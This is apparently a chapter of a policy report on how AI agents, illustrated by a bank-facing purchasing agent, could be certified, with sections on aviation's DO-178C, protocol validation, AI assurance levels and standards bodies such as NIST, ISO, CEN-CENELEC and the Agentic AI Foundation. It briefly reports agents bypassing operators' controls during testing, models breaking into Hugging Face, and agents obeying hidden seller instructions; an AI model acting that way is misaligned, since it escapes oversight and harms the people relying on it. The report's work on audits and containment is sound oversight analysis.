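For conventional software, the recognised method is to follow DO-178C, which the US standards organisation RTCA issued in December 2011. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, issued the equivalent text as ED-12C. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), calls following DO-178C "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying with the airworthiness rules. Companies don't have to use DO-178C, but those that do must follow the FAA's guidance in all applicable respects.

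The process starts with a safety assessment of the aircraft system. The worse the consequences of a failure, the higher the software's level, from D up to A. DO-178C lists objectives for each level, the activities that can meet them, and the evidence that would show the company has met them. The company must meet every objective for the software's level. It submits some of the records to the regulator and keeps the rest available on request.

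The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts DO-178C in almost the same words. Its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) also allows alternatives if they meet the underlying requirements and ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and if EASA approves them for each product. The FAA's *AC 20-171* (2011) let companies propose a replacement for all or part of the previous edition, DO-178B, if they showed how the replacement established compliance with the regulations. A voluntary method can become nearly compulsory this way, because a company that proposes an alternative has to argue its case again for each product, while its competitors use a method the regulator already knows.

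A method can also remain acceptable after it has been replaced. Both regulators let companies keep using established DO-178B processes for new software under certain conditions. For instance, the processes must have no known deficiencies, and the company must already have used them for software at the same level or higher in a certified product. A company that does this may not claim that the new software satisfies DO-178C.

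### Why the method fits learned components badly

DO-178C assumes that engineers write down what the software should do, write code that does it, and can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Testing then includes measuring coverage, which is how much of the code the tests execute.

At level A the measure is modified condition/decision coverage. For every decision in the code, the tests have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Take a line that blocks a payment if it exceeds 5,000 dollars and no manager has approved it. Three tests are enough:

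- 6,000 dollars without approval, which the software should block
- 6,000 dollars with approval, which it should allow
- 4,000 dollars without approval, which it should allow

If the programmer forgot about approvals, the software will fail the second test. If no test reaches some of the code, the engineers may have missed a requirement, or the code may have no purpose.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input passes through all the neurons to some degree. Engineers would satisfy the coverage objective by testing one flight condition, but would learn almost nothing about how the network behaves in others. Tracing requirements also fails, because nobody can identify the weights that implement a particular requirement. The intended behaviour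 comes from the training data, so a gap in the data can do the same damage as a missing requirement in ordinary software. The network may also behave slightly differently on the aircraft's small computer than on the powerful machines used for training.

A joint committee of EUROCAE and the engineering association SAE reviewed the existing standards and published its findings in 2021. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* describes the findings as an analysis of "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used" for AI. Since then, the committee's main job has been to write a replacement for the parts that don't work.

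### Where aviation's work on machine learning stands

While that replacement is pending, the FAA agrees on methods with individual companies and records them in documents called issue papers. Its best-known case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins submitted descriptions of the network, its intended operating conditions, and its training data and process, along with test results. The FAA approved a means of compliance based on this evidence.

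Bezzecchi and colleagues present the case as proof that regulators can certify new kinds of algorithm under existing procedures. One of the three works for Collins, and the case was easy by design, because the software is at level D and only gives advice, which the pilot can ignore. The case shows that a case-by-case route can work for a narrow system with little power to do harm, but it is much weaker evidence about a system that acts by itself.

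EASA began with general guidance instead. In it, EASA asks developers for "learning assurance", planned work to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model will perform well on data it hasn't seen. At first EASA would consider only learned components that were below levels A and B and had been trained before use on labelled examples. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is supposed to apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

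In June EASA (2026) also released a draft of its third concept paper, which covers reinforcement learning (training by reward) and operations in which no human may be present. The comment period closed in August. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) stressed that performance depends heavily on training and operational data, and that AI cannot justify lowering safety expectations.

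The joint standard that both regulators need, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. The committee writing the standard has existed since 2019. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

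Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition of the standard will cover only levels C and D, because the working group, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for the two higher levels. Even after publication, each regulator must recognise the standard before it counts as acceptable. EASA's main worry was whether it would arrive in time for the AI Act rules. The FAA objected to its emphasis on how a developer builds a model and wanted more evaluation of the finished model, including its expected error and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.

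A body that approves purchasing agents could copy aviation's general rule and its recognised means of compliance, but not its methods. Even the planned standard deals mainly with fixed models in a well-understood setting, while a purchasing agent reads whatever sellers put on their websites.

### Tests for a candidate protocol

Tuan and Sanyal's proposed protocol for business agents is a useful trial case. It starts from an "operational envelope", a formal statement of what the agent may do, in which areas, under which rules and with how much autonomy. Software combines this with a machine-readable description of the industry's regulations to generate test scenarios. Each regulation produces at least one scenario in which the agent should apply it correctly and one in which the agent should detect a violation. Numerical limits get extra scenarios just below and just above them, which for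 the purchasing agent would mean orders of 4,999 and 5,001 dollars. The final verdict on the agent is approved, conditional or rejected.

A governance body should first want evidence that the protocol is valid. The most direct evidence comes from giving it agents with known defects and counting how many pass. Tuan and Sanyal generated 1,800 scenarios and compared them with 125 legal requirements and 25 planted faults. Their main result is that the scenarios covered 48.3% of the requirements, against 33.1% for a common approach that invents different types of customer. The advantage over simply asking a language model to write tests was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. A language model judged what each scenario covered, and they left a comparison with human judges to future work. On this evidence, an agent could break an uncovered requirement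 and still be approved. The protocol might help a company find problems, but a regulator would be unwise to accept its approval as proof of compliance.

Different testers also need to get similar results from the same agent. Some disagreement is due to chance. If two laboratories each try 400 attacks on an agent, and 10% of such attacks succeed on average, their measured rates will often differ by two or three percentage points, and by more than about four points only one time in twenty. A gap of 15 points would mean they were in effect running different tests, perhaps because one allowed the agent more time or counted partial failures. Tuan and Sanyal repeated their comparison with three families of language model and again found an advantage over the invented customers. That makes the result less likely to be specific to one model, but it doesn't show that another team would get the same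 result.

Government AI institutes have started to work on this problem together. Their international network ran joint testing exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, then a third on agents. Participants in the third came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led on cybersecurity. The participants used tasks from public benchmarks and focused on problems with the testing methods rather than on how well particular models scored. A governance body could use the same design to measure how much laboratories' results differ before it sets a pass mark. Even if the results agreed perfectly, the test might not be valid, because every laboratory could be making the same mistake.

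Resistance to gaming matters most when passing is valuable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends test environments that the company cannot watch or influence, and auditors who define their own measures instead of confirming the company's. Generating new scenarios for each test helps, but if the generator is public, the company can run it thousands of times and train its agent on the results.

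A protocol may be impractical because of the access it needs. A checker who never gets a model's weights can't use a method that depends on them, which is another example of the audit gap. Secure computing environments might help, since they let an auditor analyze a model without being able to copy it. Brundage and colleagues mention that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested one such system, but so far only on small models that were not in commercial use.

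Running the protocol can be dangerous too. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were being tested at the time. Auditors may also need a version of a model without its safeguards to estimate the worst it could do, and it would be a serious problem if somebody stole that version. Testers can give a purchasing agent invented sellers and an account that holds no real money, which protects outsiders but makes the test less realistic.

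The protocol's price should also be proportionate to the risk. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that the simplest audit in their scheme would cost 300,000 to 600,000 dollars. That is a small expense for a leading AI developer but far too much for a company whose agent buys printer paper. If a regulator accepted only expensive protocols, small firms might have to stop using agents or use them without telling anyone.

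Finally, a company that fails should be able to find out why and object. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured way to correct factual errors but no control over the conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues want a record of the evidence and analytical decisions behind each finding. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, similarly argues that when automatic systems block unsafe commands in buildings, someone has to audit those systems, declare their margins of error and provide a remedy when they are wrong. These demands conflict with the secrecy that protects a test from gaming. One compromise is to publish scenarios after retiring them and let an independent reviewer see the current ones when a company appeals.

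### Whether to accept a protocol before validating it

Courts faced a version of this question long before AI agents existed. For decades, forensic examiners told juries that a bite mark, fingerprint or bullet matched a suspect, often with little research on how frequently such matches were wrong. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of scientists who advised the US president, reviewed these methods in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. The council distinguished whether studies had shown a method to be reliable in principle from whether a particular examiner had applied it reliably. It concluded that experience and professional qualifications cannot make up for missing studies.

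The best evidence came from testing examiners on samples whose correct answers the researchers knew. The council accepted fingerprint comparison as a method, but calculated that its false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 based on one study and 1 in 18 based on another. Bite-mark comparison fell far short of the council's standard. The council found only one properly designed study of matching bullets to guns and wanted more. The US Justice Department declined to adopt the council's recommendations on what courts should admit, so some methods remained acceptable after the council had found their validity unproven.

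Kalkar and colleagues cite the review as a precedent for AI. They argue that a method may not support the conclusion even when an evaluator has shown they can carry it out correctly. They give examples of regulators in other fields that ask for evidence about the method itself. The US Food and Drug Administration expects data showing that a laboratory procedure suits its purpose, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks applicants in its guidance to compare the predictions of reactor models with experimental results.

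The argument for insisting on validation first can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Once a governance body accepts a protocol, banks and other people will act on a pass.
2. They can do so sensibly only if they have some idea of the protocol's false pass rate.
3. Nobody knows that rate until someone has validated the protocol.
4. People who trust a misleading pass take bigger risks than people who have no pass to rely on.
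5. Therefore no body should accept a protocol before someone has validated it.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Suppose a bank deals with 100 purchasing agents, and 20 of them would each send one payment to a fraudster. Without a protocol, the bank caps every payment at 500 dollars and can lose 10,000 dollars. It then adopts an unvalidated protocol that catches half of the bad agents. If the bank raises the cap to 5,000 dollars for agents that pass, the ten bad agents the protocol missed can cost it 50,000 dollars. If it keeps the old cap, it can lose only 5,000 dollars. Whether a weak check helps or harms the bank therefore depends on whether the bank relaxes its other precautions.

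People who reject the conclusion say that waiting leaves agents unchecked. Companies are already using them, and without an accepted protocol they rely on their own tests or on none. Validation can also take years, as aviation has found, and researchers learn about a method's failures partly by watching people use it. Ghoroghi argues that an imperfect check is different in kind from no check, as an imperfect court is from no court. But he is describing a system that physically stops unsafe commands, which prevents some harm even if nobody trusts it. A certificate has an effect only when somebody trusts it, so his argument doesn't fully apply to certificates.

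The second premise is also too broad, because it holds only for passes. If a tester shows that the purchasing agent sent money to a fake seller, and can make it happen again, the bank can act on that without knowing the protocol's false pass rate. A governance body could therefore accept an unvalidated attack test as grounds for rejecting an agent long before accepting it as grounds for approval. It would still have to confirm that the attack was realistic, or false fails would keep companies from using good agents.

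Kalkar and colleagues propose to resolve the dilemma in stages. The standards and institutions for validating methods do not exist yet, so an oversight body, which need not be part of government, would for now designate evaluators based on what can already be checked: their technical expertise, knowledge of the field and quality management. A standards body would set minimum requirements for evaluations and identify which claims evaluators can already measure well enough and which have no reliable method. Evaluators would take on further duties as methods improve, and would eventually have to use validated methods to be designated. Until then, they would have to disclose when no method is reliable enough to answer a question they are asked.

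They also divide up the work of validation. Research bodies and measurement institutes would run validation studies and share their test materials so that others could repeat the studies. Evaluators would have to justify their choice of method for each question, and the designating body would inspect their work to decide whether the justification was good enough.

This seems better than either waiting or accepting everything, but a bank could easily assume that a designated evaluator uses a validated method, and the required disclosure only helps if the bank reads it. The plan also sets no deadline for validation, and evaluators who earn a living from an unvalidated method have little reason to hurry. A governance body could accept such methods for a fixed period, say two years, and drop any that had no published validation study by then.

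### Graded levels of assurance

Another way to avoid a yes-or-no decision is to accept an audit and state how much confidence it deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the most advanced AI developers. Brundage is at the research institute AVERI, and some co-authors come from organisations that evaluate AI models and would probably gain work if audits became common.

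| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Rough cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Test the system through an interface for weeks or a few months, read selected documents, interview key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | Already achievable | 300,000–600,000 |
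| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months with some access to internals, repeat a sample of the company's tests, check decision records | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment | 1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Monitor the company for years with full access to models and relevant staff | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Several million a year |
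| AAL-4, very high | Add several independent teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Evasion methods unknown to the designers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | Several million a year |

The levels differ largely in how much the auditors take on trust. At AAL-1, auditors mostly believe what the company tells them, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not call this an audit. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves but still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. AAL-4 is meant to hold up against a well-funded opponent with a strong motive to cheat, such as a rival government. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

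The labels would make it harder to present three weeks of testing as a full investigation. If an AAL-1 auditor reported finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, readers would know from the label that the auditor had limited access and didn't look for concealment.

Levels such as AAL-2 rank audits by access, time and independence, not by measured error rate. If a probe for deception actually responds to something else, an auditor who relies on it will get wrong answers whether the audit lasts three weeks or three years, even with complete access. A bank that hears a developer has passed at AAL-2 should still ask which methods the auditors used and how many planted faults those methods had missed.

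## Who writes the standards for AI agents

When a bank asks an auditor which methods it used, the auditor may name a standard. The bank then needs to know who wrote it and why anyone follows it. Companies follow some standards because doing so brings a legal benefit, and others because experts from many countries or companies agreed on the text. A protocol can also spread because other companies' products already use it. A few standards are computer code, which can reject anything that doesn't comply.

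A document can have more than one of these sources of authority. An ISO standard has no legal force when ISO publishes it, but a government can write it into a law, or a bank can write it into a contract. Governments also publish a lot of guidance on AI agents that nobody has to follow.

### Standards with legal effect

The EU's AI Act sets general requirements, such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. It leaves most of the technical detail to two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of European countries. Experts draft the standards in a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The national bodies then vote, and the votes of larger countries count for more.

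The process starts when the European Commission requests a standard. EU law calls the resulting text a harmonised standard. Once the national bodies have approved it, the Commission checks whether it meets the request and, if so, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From that point, under Article 40 of the AI Act, a system that complies with the standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. National approval alone does not create this presumption. As with DO-178C in aviation, a company may meet the legal requirements by other means.

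JTC 21 missed the April 2025 deadline set in the Commission's 2023 request. Its first text to reach public consultation, on quality management, did so only in October 2025. That month CEN and CENELEC agreed to let some delayed texts skip the final vote, and they hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

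Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that don't meet the request or don't protect fundamental rights well enough. It can do this only if there is also no suitable harmonised standard already published or expected within a reasonable time. Representatives of the member states vote on the Commission's text. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but a company that departs from them has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. If a harmonised standard later covers the same requirements, the Commission has to repeal the overlapping specifications.

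This arrangement gives the standards bodies a reason to hurry, but the threat is credible only if the Commission can find enough engineers to write the specifications. Neither route would help much with an AI agent that buys office supplies for a company. The Commission's request covers high-risk AI systems in general, and such an agent probably isn't one, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring but not purchasing.

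China also has a national standard for how agents connect to one another. Interconnection standards cover matters such as how an agent identifies itself, describes what it can do, finds other agents and exchanges messages with them. Technical committees draft Chinese national standards, and a state agency approves them. Standards with the prefix GB are mandatory, those with GB/T are recommended, and GB/Z documents are guidance. Chinese law reserves mandatory standards for matters such as health, safety and national security, so rules on how agents connect would normally be voluntary. Suppliers may still have to follow them if a regulator refers to them in binding rules or a state-owned buyer requires them in its contracts.

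### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

In the United States, NIST's work on agents does not legally bind private companies. NIST staff ask for comments, read them and decide what to publish without a vote.

The work began in January 2026 with NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which asked how to measure and improve the security of agents. On 17 February NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, led by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The initiative has three pillars, which NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes in more detail:

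- **Industry-led standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines for industry to draw on. It also wants the United States to lead the work on agents in international standards bodies.
- **Open protocols.** NIST looks for whatever stops agents from different suppliers working together. The National Science Foundation, which funds research, pays for the development and security of open-source software for agents.
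- **Research.** NIST studies how agents can prove their identity, and develops security evaluations. It wants these evaluations to help people write protocols and to help consumers compare products.

The security evaluations are the most relevant to a bank that wants to know whether an agent will obey a dishonest seller. So far, though, most of the initiative's output has reported other people's views. The request on security closed on 9 March, and Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) reported the results in May in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*. Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that worries about security are holding back adoption. They thought established computer security principles were still relevant but needed adapting. They also wanted the government to advise on implementation, help organisations share information and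 promote standards. CAISI planned listening sessions from April on the obstacles to using AI in finance, health care and education.

NIST has made more progress on identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) started with basic questions, such as which standards already exist, whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, and how to issue and withdraw its keys. It received more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. In a post based on the comments, NIST said that many of the problems had troubled identity systems for decades.

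The result came in October, when Booth and three colleagues listed ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Under these principles, every agent has an identity separate from its user's, and others can trace it back to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and a human gets involved when more is at stake. The agent's permissions stay separate from its decisions about what to try, and it can't alter the record of its actions. A company that followed these principles would give its purchasing agent its own login instead of a generic service account, and would keep the 5,000-dollar limit in software that the model cannot change.

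These are design principles, so a laboratory couldn't use them to pass or fail an agent. According to Biometric Update, NIST accepts that current technology and standards don't fully satisfy all ten. NIST published them on a blog, and they are meant to guide demonstrations with commercial products and eventually a practice guide with worked examples. In November the project was still collecting comments. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* explains that the project will release material and review feedback continuously instead of setting a fixed comment period. This lets NIST respond quickly, but makes it harder for a company to know when a text is stable enough to build on.

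The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to use for AI. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, so anyone searching for NIST's work on agents has to try both the old and new terms.

Some of NIST's other work could be more important. NIST is adapting its main catalogue of security controls to AI and has proposed separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents. Federal agencies generally have to apply this catalogue to their own systems, so they may be less free than private companies to ignore these versions. In October, NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for AI developers whose agents bypass their operators' controls during training or testing. The practices range from watching for unexpected activity to confirming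 that an agent is contained before it resumes work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST plans further guidance, including on incidents that involve autonomous agents in general, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

NIST also runs a consortium of outside organisations, and one of the consortium's groups writes "zero drafts" on testing and evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes these as early versions of standards for private standards bodies to take over. Agreed tests for AI could well start as these drafts. The consortium has had about 280 members, and NIST admits new ones with relevant technical skills on a first-come, first-served basis. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* points out that NIST has not published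 records of the consortium's meetings or goals, so outsiders can't easily tell what it has achieved.

Voluntary guidance can still become hard to avoid. Pillsbury, a US law firm, notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what financial supervisors expect and what large buyers demand. A bank might follow the ten principles to avoid having to justify ignoring them to its supervisor, and then require the same of every company whose agent uses its accounts.

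### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, is also voluntary but more specific about what a company should do with an agent. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority wrote it and invited feedback. The authority asks companies to limit an agent's access and autonomy before they use it, to make particular people responsible for it, to add technical controls, and to tell users what they need to know.

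The framework also advises companies to test before deployment whether an agent completes its task, follows policy and uses its tools correctly, both in single steps and across whole workflows. Very little other official guidance on agents covers testing in this much detail. But the framework sets no common tasks, number of trials or pass mark, so two companies could follow it, test their purchasing agents on different orders, and report success rates that can't be meaningfully compared.

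### Standards by consensus

The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, which belongs to a joint committee of ISO and IEC called JTC 1. Its members are countries, each represented by its national standards body. A draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. If 24 participating countries vote and nobody else does, a draft passes at 18 to 6 but fails at 17 to 7, because although more than two thirds are in favour, 29% of the votes are against.

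SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. The organisation has to assess risks and effects on people, set objectives, audit itself and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. An outside certifier can audit the system and issue a certificate. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers.

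The certificate applies to the organisation. It doesn't establish that any AI product is safe or accurate, and the standard has no pass marks for an agent's behaviour. The organisation chooses the certificate's scope, so a company could certify its customer service department while its AI purchasing agent falls outside that scope.

Even if the purchasing agent is within the scope, the auditor mainly looks at how the company manages it. The auditor checks whether someone considered the risk of payments above 5,000 dollars, who chose the controls and whether anyone reviews them. If the agent pays 8,000 dollars without approval, the company can keep its certificate as long as it records the incident, finds the cause and fixes the procedure. That is reasonable for a management standard, since every organisation makes mistakes and a good one deals with them properly. However, a bank would be wrong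 to treat the certificate as evidence that the limit holds.

Following ISO/IEC 42001 also gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. JTC 21 is writing a separate standard on quality management because a system under the Act must be built around the Act's legal requirements, while ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set many of its own objectives.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards for the internet. It has no members and takes no formal votes. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and the group's chairs judge whether there is "rough consensus", meaning the group has dealt with the serious objections even if some people still disagree. A steering group then reviews the text before publication. This process produced OAuth, the permission system that many agents already use. One IETF working group is developing a way for automated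 programs to sign their requests to websites, which would help a seller find out whose agent is visiting. Nobody has to use an IETF standard, but software that ignores the common ones can't communicate with much of the internet.

The OpenID Foundation, whose standards let people use one account to sign in to many services, has its members vote on its final specifications. It also published *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, the 2025 paper that describes a single token naming both the user and the agent. This discussion paper sets no requirements for agents to meet, but the standards it recommends do.

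### Protocols that spread by adoption

Companies wrote most of the protocols that agents use. Anthropic created MCP, which connects agents to tools, and Google created A2A, which lets agents give work to each other. In December 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up the Agentic AI Foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects. Anthropic contributed MCP, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving agents written instructions about a software project. The large technology companies that fund the foundation have seats on its governing board, which controls the budget, but the people who maintain each protocol decide its technical content.

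*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the foundation's main value is that it brought the protocols into a neutral institution early. Companies that depend on a protocol need an orderly way to change versions and check whether products conform. Most of the paper's contributors have an interest in the foundation's success because they work for Microsoft, one of its largest funders.

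Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the protocols leave gaps. MCP standardises how tools are described and receive requests, but a tool's description doesn't show that a particular request is authorised or safe. The quality of MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, varies a lot. They conclude that companies have to add their own controls, such as isolation, audits and approval steps.

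A2A has a similar limitation. Each agent publishes an "Agent Card" that lists what it can do, but doesn't have to reveal its plans, tools or instructions. This lets companies cooperate without giving away how their agents work, but it also makes it harder to verify what an agent did or to decide who is liable when something goes wrong. Xiong and colleagues describe how to check Agent Cards on a large scale as a question that is still open. A purchasing agent could follow A2A perfectly even if its card listed a spending limit that didn't exist.

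No law requires a seller to support MCP or A2A. But if most sellers offer their catalogues through MCP, an agent that doesn't support it can't shop with them. Companies can also make a private standard compulsory by contract. For example, an insurer could require AIUC-1, an agent standard from a company that works with insurers.

### ERC-8004 and the choice of method

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for agents on Ethereum, a blockchain. Many computers maintain this shared database, so no single operator can quietly change its records. Contributors from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Google and Coinbase wrote the proposal. Anyone can propose an ERC, and volunteer editors check its form, but nobody votes on whether companies should use it. ERC-8004's rules take effect through code that runs on the blockchain.

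The standard has separate registries for agents' identities, feedback from their users, and the results of independent checks. In the registry of checks, the agent's owner names a validator and posts a hash of the evidence and a link to it. The validator can examine the evidence by any method and posts a score from 0 to 100, with an optional link to its reasoning. The code accepts a score only from the validator that the owner named, but it cannot verify that the validator checked the evidence.

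The proposal mentions several possible methods, including cryptographic proofs, secure hardware, and re-execution by validators who risk losing a deposit, but it doesn't require any of them. It also leaves payments and penalties for validators to other systems. The argument for this design is that different tasks need different amounts of assurance. Someone whose agent orders a pizza can rely on other customers' ratings, while a hospital that uses an agent for diagnosis should want much more assurance. If an official body had to choose one method for both, that method would probably be unsuitable for at least one of them.

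Before a bank can use a score, it has to decide which validators to believe, which methods are good enough and how recent the check must be. Averaging every score in the registry would be a mistake. If nine friendly validators give an agent 100 and one careful validator gives it 20, the average is still 92.

The owner can also shop around for a validator that will pass the agent. Suppose each validator has a 20% chance of passing a bad agent, and their mistakes are independent. An owner who asks ten of them will get at least one pass about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). The failures stay in the registry, so a bank that looks at the full record will see about eight of them. The owner could hide them by registering the same agent again under a new identity and asking only the validator that passed it.

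Most users won't decide for themselves which checks to trust. They will rely on a green tick from a wallet, marketplace or bank, and someone at that company has to choose the rule for awarding it. A marketplace that lists only agents with at least 90 points from five named validators is a governance body, because it has decided which checks count and who may run them.

ERC-8004 removes the need for a single official body and lets users and platforms decide instead. A bank that dislikes one marketplace's rule can write its own, and researchers can offer a new method without waiting for a committee. But a marketplace doesn't have to consult anyone, explain its choice of validators or hear an appeal from a company it has excluded. If one marketplace came to dominate, its private rule could matter as much as an official standard, yet the marketplace wouldn't have to follow the procedures that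 bind official bodies.

### How to read a document's standing

The documents in this field look much more alike than they are. Many have numbered sections, formal definitions and requirements in capital letters, such as "MUST" and "SHALL". The following questions are more useful than the layout:

| Document | Who approved the text? | Does anyone have to follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| An individual's Internet-Draft | Only its author | No |
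| NIST's ten principles on agent identity | NIST staff | No, but supervisors and buyers may ask about them |
| MCP | The people who maintain the protocol | No, but an agent needs it to use tools offered through MCP |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | National standards bodies | Only if a law or contract requires it |
| A harmonised standard with a reference in the Official Journal | European national standards bodies, then the Commission | No, but following it gives a presumption of conformity |
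| EU common specifications | The Commission, after member states vote | A company must follow them or justify an equivalent |

Internet-Drafts cause particular confusion because they appear on the IETF's website. Anyone can submit one, and it lasts for at most six months unless the author updates it. *AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026), for example, is an Internet-Draft with "Cryptographic Verification Standard" in its subtitle. Hillier works for a company called Certisyn. The IETF's page lists the draft as an individual submission with no responsible director and no assigned stream (the route a text takes towards publication). Under its boilerplate notice, readers should cite it only as "work in progress", and it expires in February 2027.

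Hillier's draft describes a monthly record of how well a company governs its AI in eight areas, including access control, logging and incident response. The company gets one of three levels in each area, and its overall level is normally the lowest of the eight. An operator would decide which organisations may issue these records. Hillier promises results that outsiders can reconstruct, but the draft omits the scoring method, so a bank couldn't work out a company's level from the draft alone. He also states that the draft covers the governance of AI use, "not the AI itself", so a top rating wouldn't directly measure how often a purchasing agent obeys a hidden instruction.

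Another draft, *Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)* (Larsson, 2026), is closer to what the bank wants. It proposes a signed file that states an agent's permitted tools, spending limits and supervisor. In one example, an agent that processes invoices may read and flag them but may not approve payments, and it needs approval for anything above 10,000 euros. An agent that creates another agent can't give it more authority than it has itself. These rules are sensible, and a company could adopt them now.

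The header of the draft gives its intended status as "Standards Track", which records what Larsson hopes it will become and is not an endorsement. He states that no IETF working group has adopted it. The draft proposes its own governing council. It was due to expire on 5 October 2026.

An Internet-Draft's file name shows roughly how far it has got. Individual drafts usually have the author's surname after the word "draft", as both of these do, while drafts that a working group has adopted have "ietf" there instead. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which it can still change or abandon. Published documents are called RFCs, but some are only informational or experimental. A company that claims to comply with an "IETF standard" should be able to give the RFC's number and status.

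### What the standards cover so far

A bank that deals with the company's purchasing agent can already find plenty of material on how to identify the agent and who authorised it, although this material isn't yet well integrated. Widely used protocols cover how the agent communicates with sellers and tools. ISO/IEC 42001 gives auditors definite requirements to check the company's management against.

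These documents contain much less on how the agent behaves. None of them sets an agreed test of whether a purchasing agent resists hidden instructions, with specified attacks, a number of trials and a pass mark. Singapore's advice on testing and NIST's planned evaluations are a start, and NIST's zero drafts may eventually lead to an international standard.

An agent's behaviour is harder to standardise than the format of its messages. Engineers can agree on whether a message is correctly formatted, but they may reasonably disagree about whether an agent made a mistake by buying a slightly more expensive printer. Attackers also change their methods, so a fixed list of attacks goes out of date before a committee can approve it. NIST has begun to address the gaming of public tests with a programme that evaluates models on data it withholds from developers. ExecutiveGov reports that the programme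 began in July.

A standard could avoid some of these difficulties by fixing the test procedure but not the attacks. It could specify how testers choose fresh attacks, how many independent trials they run, what counts as a failure, and what they must report about the agent's version and tools. The bank could then set its own pass mark based on how much money it has at risk.

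## How the standard setters are held to account

A bank that sets its own pass mark for purchasing agents still relies on whoever wrote the test. If a company that sells such agents wrote the rules for choosing which attacks to include in the test, it could leave out those its own agent fails to resist.

Economists and lawyers call it capture when a body that makes or checks rules comes to serve the people it should constrain. This can happen without bribery if committee members depend on one side for money, hear only from that side, or know too little to disagree with it.

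### Capture and expert influence

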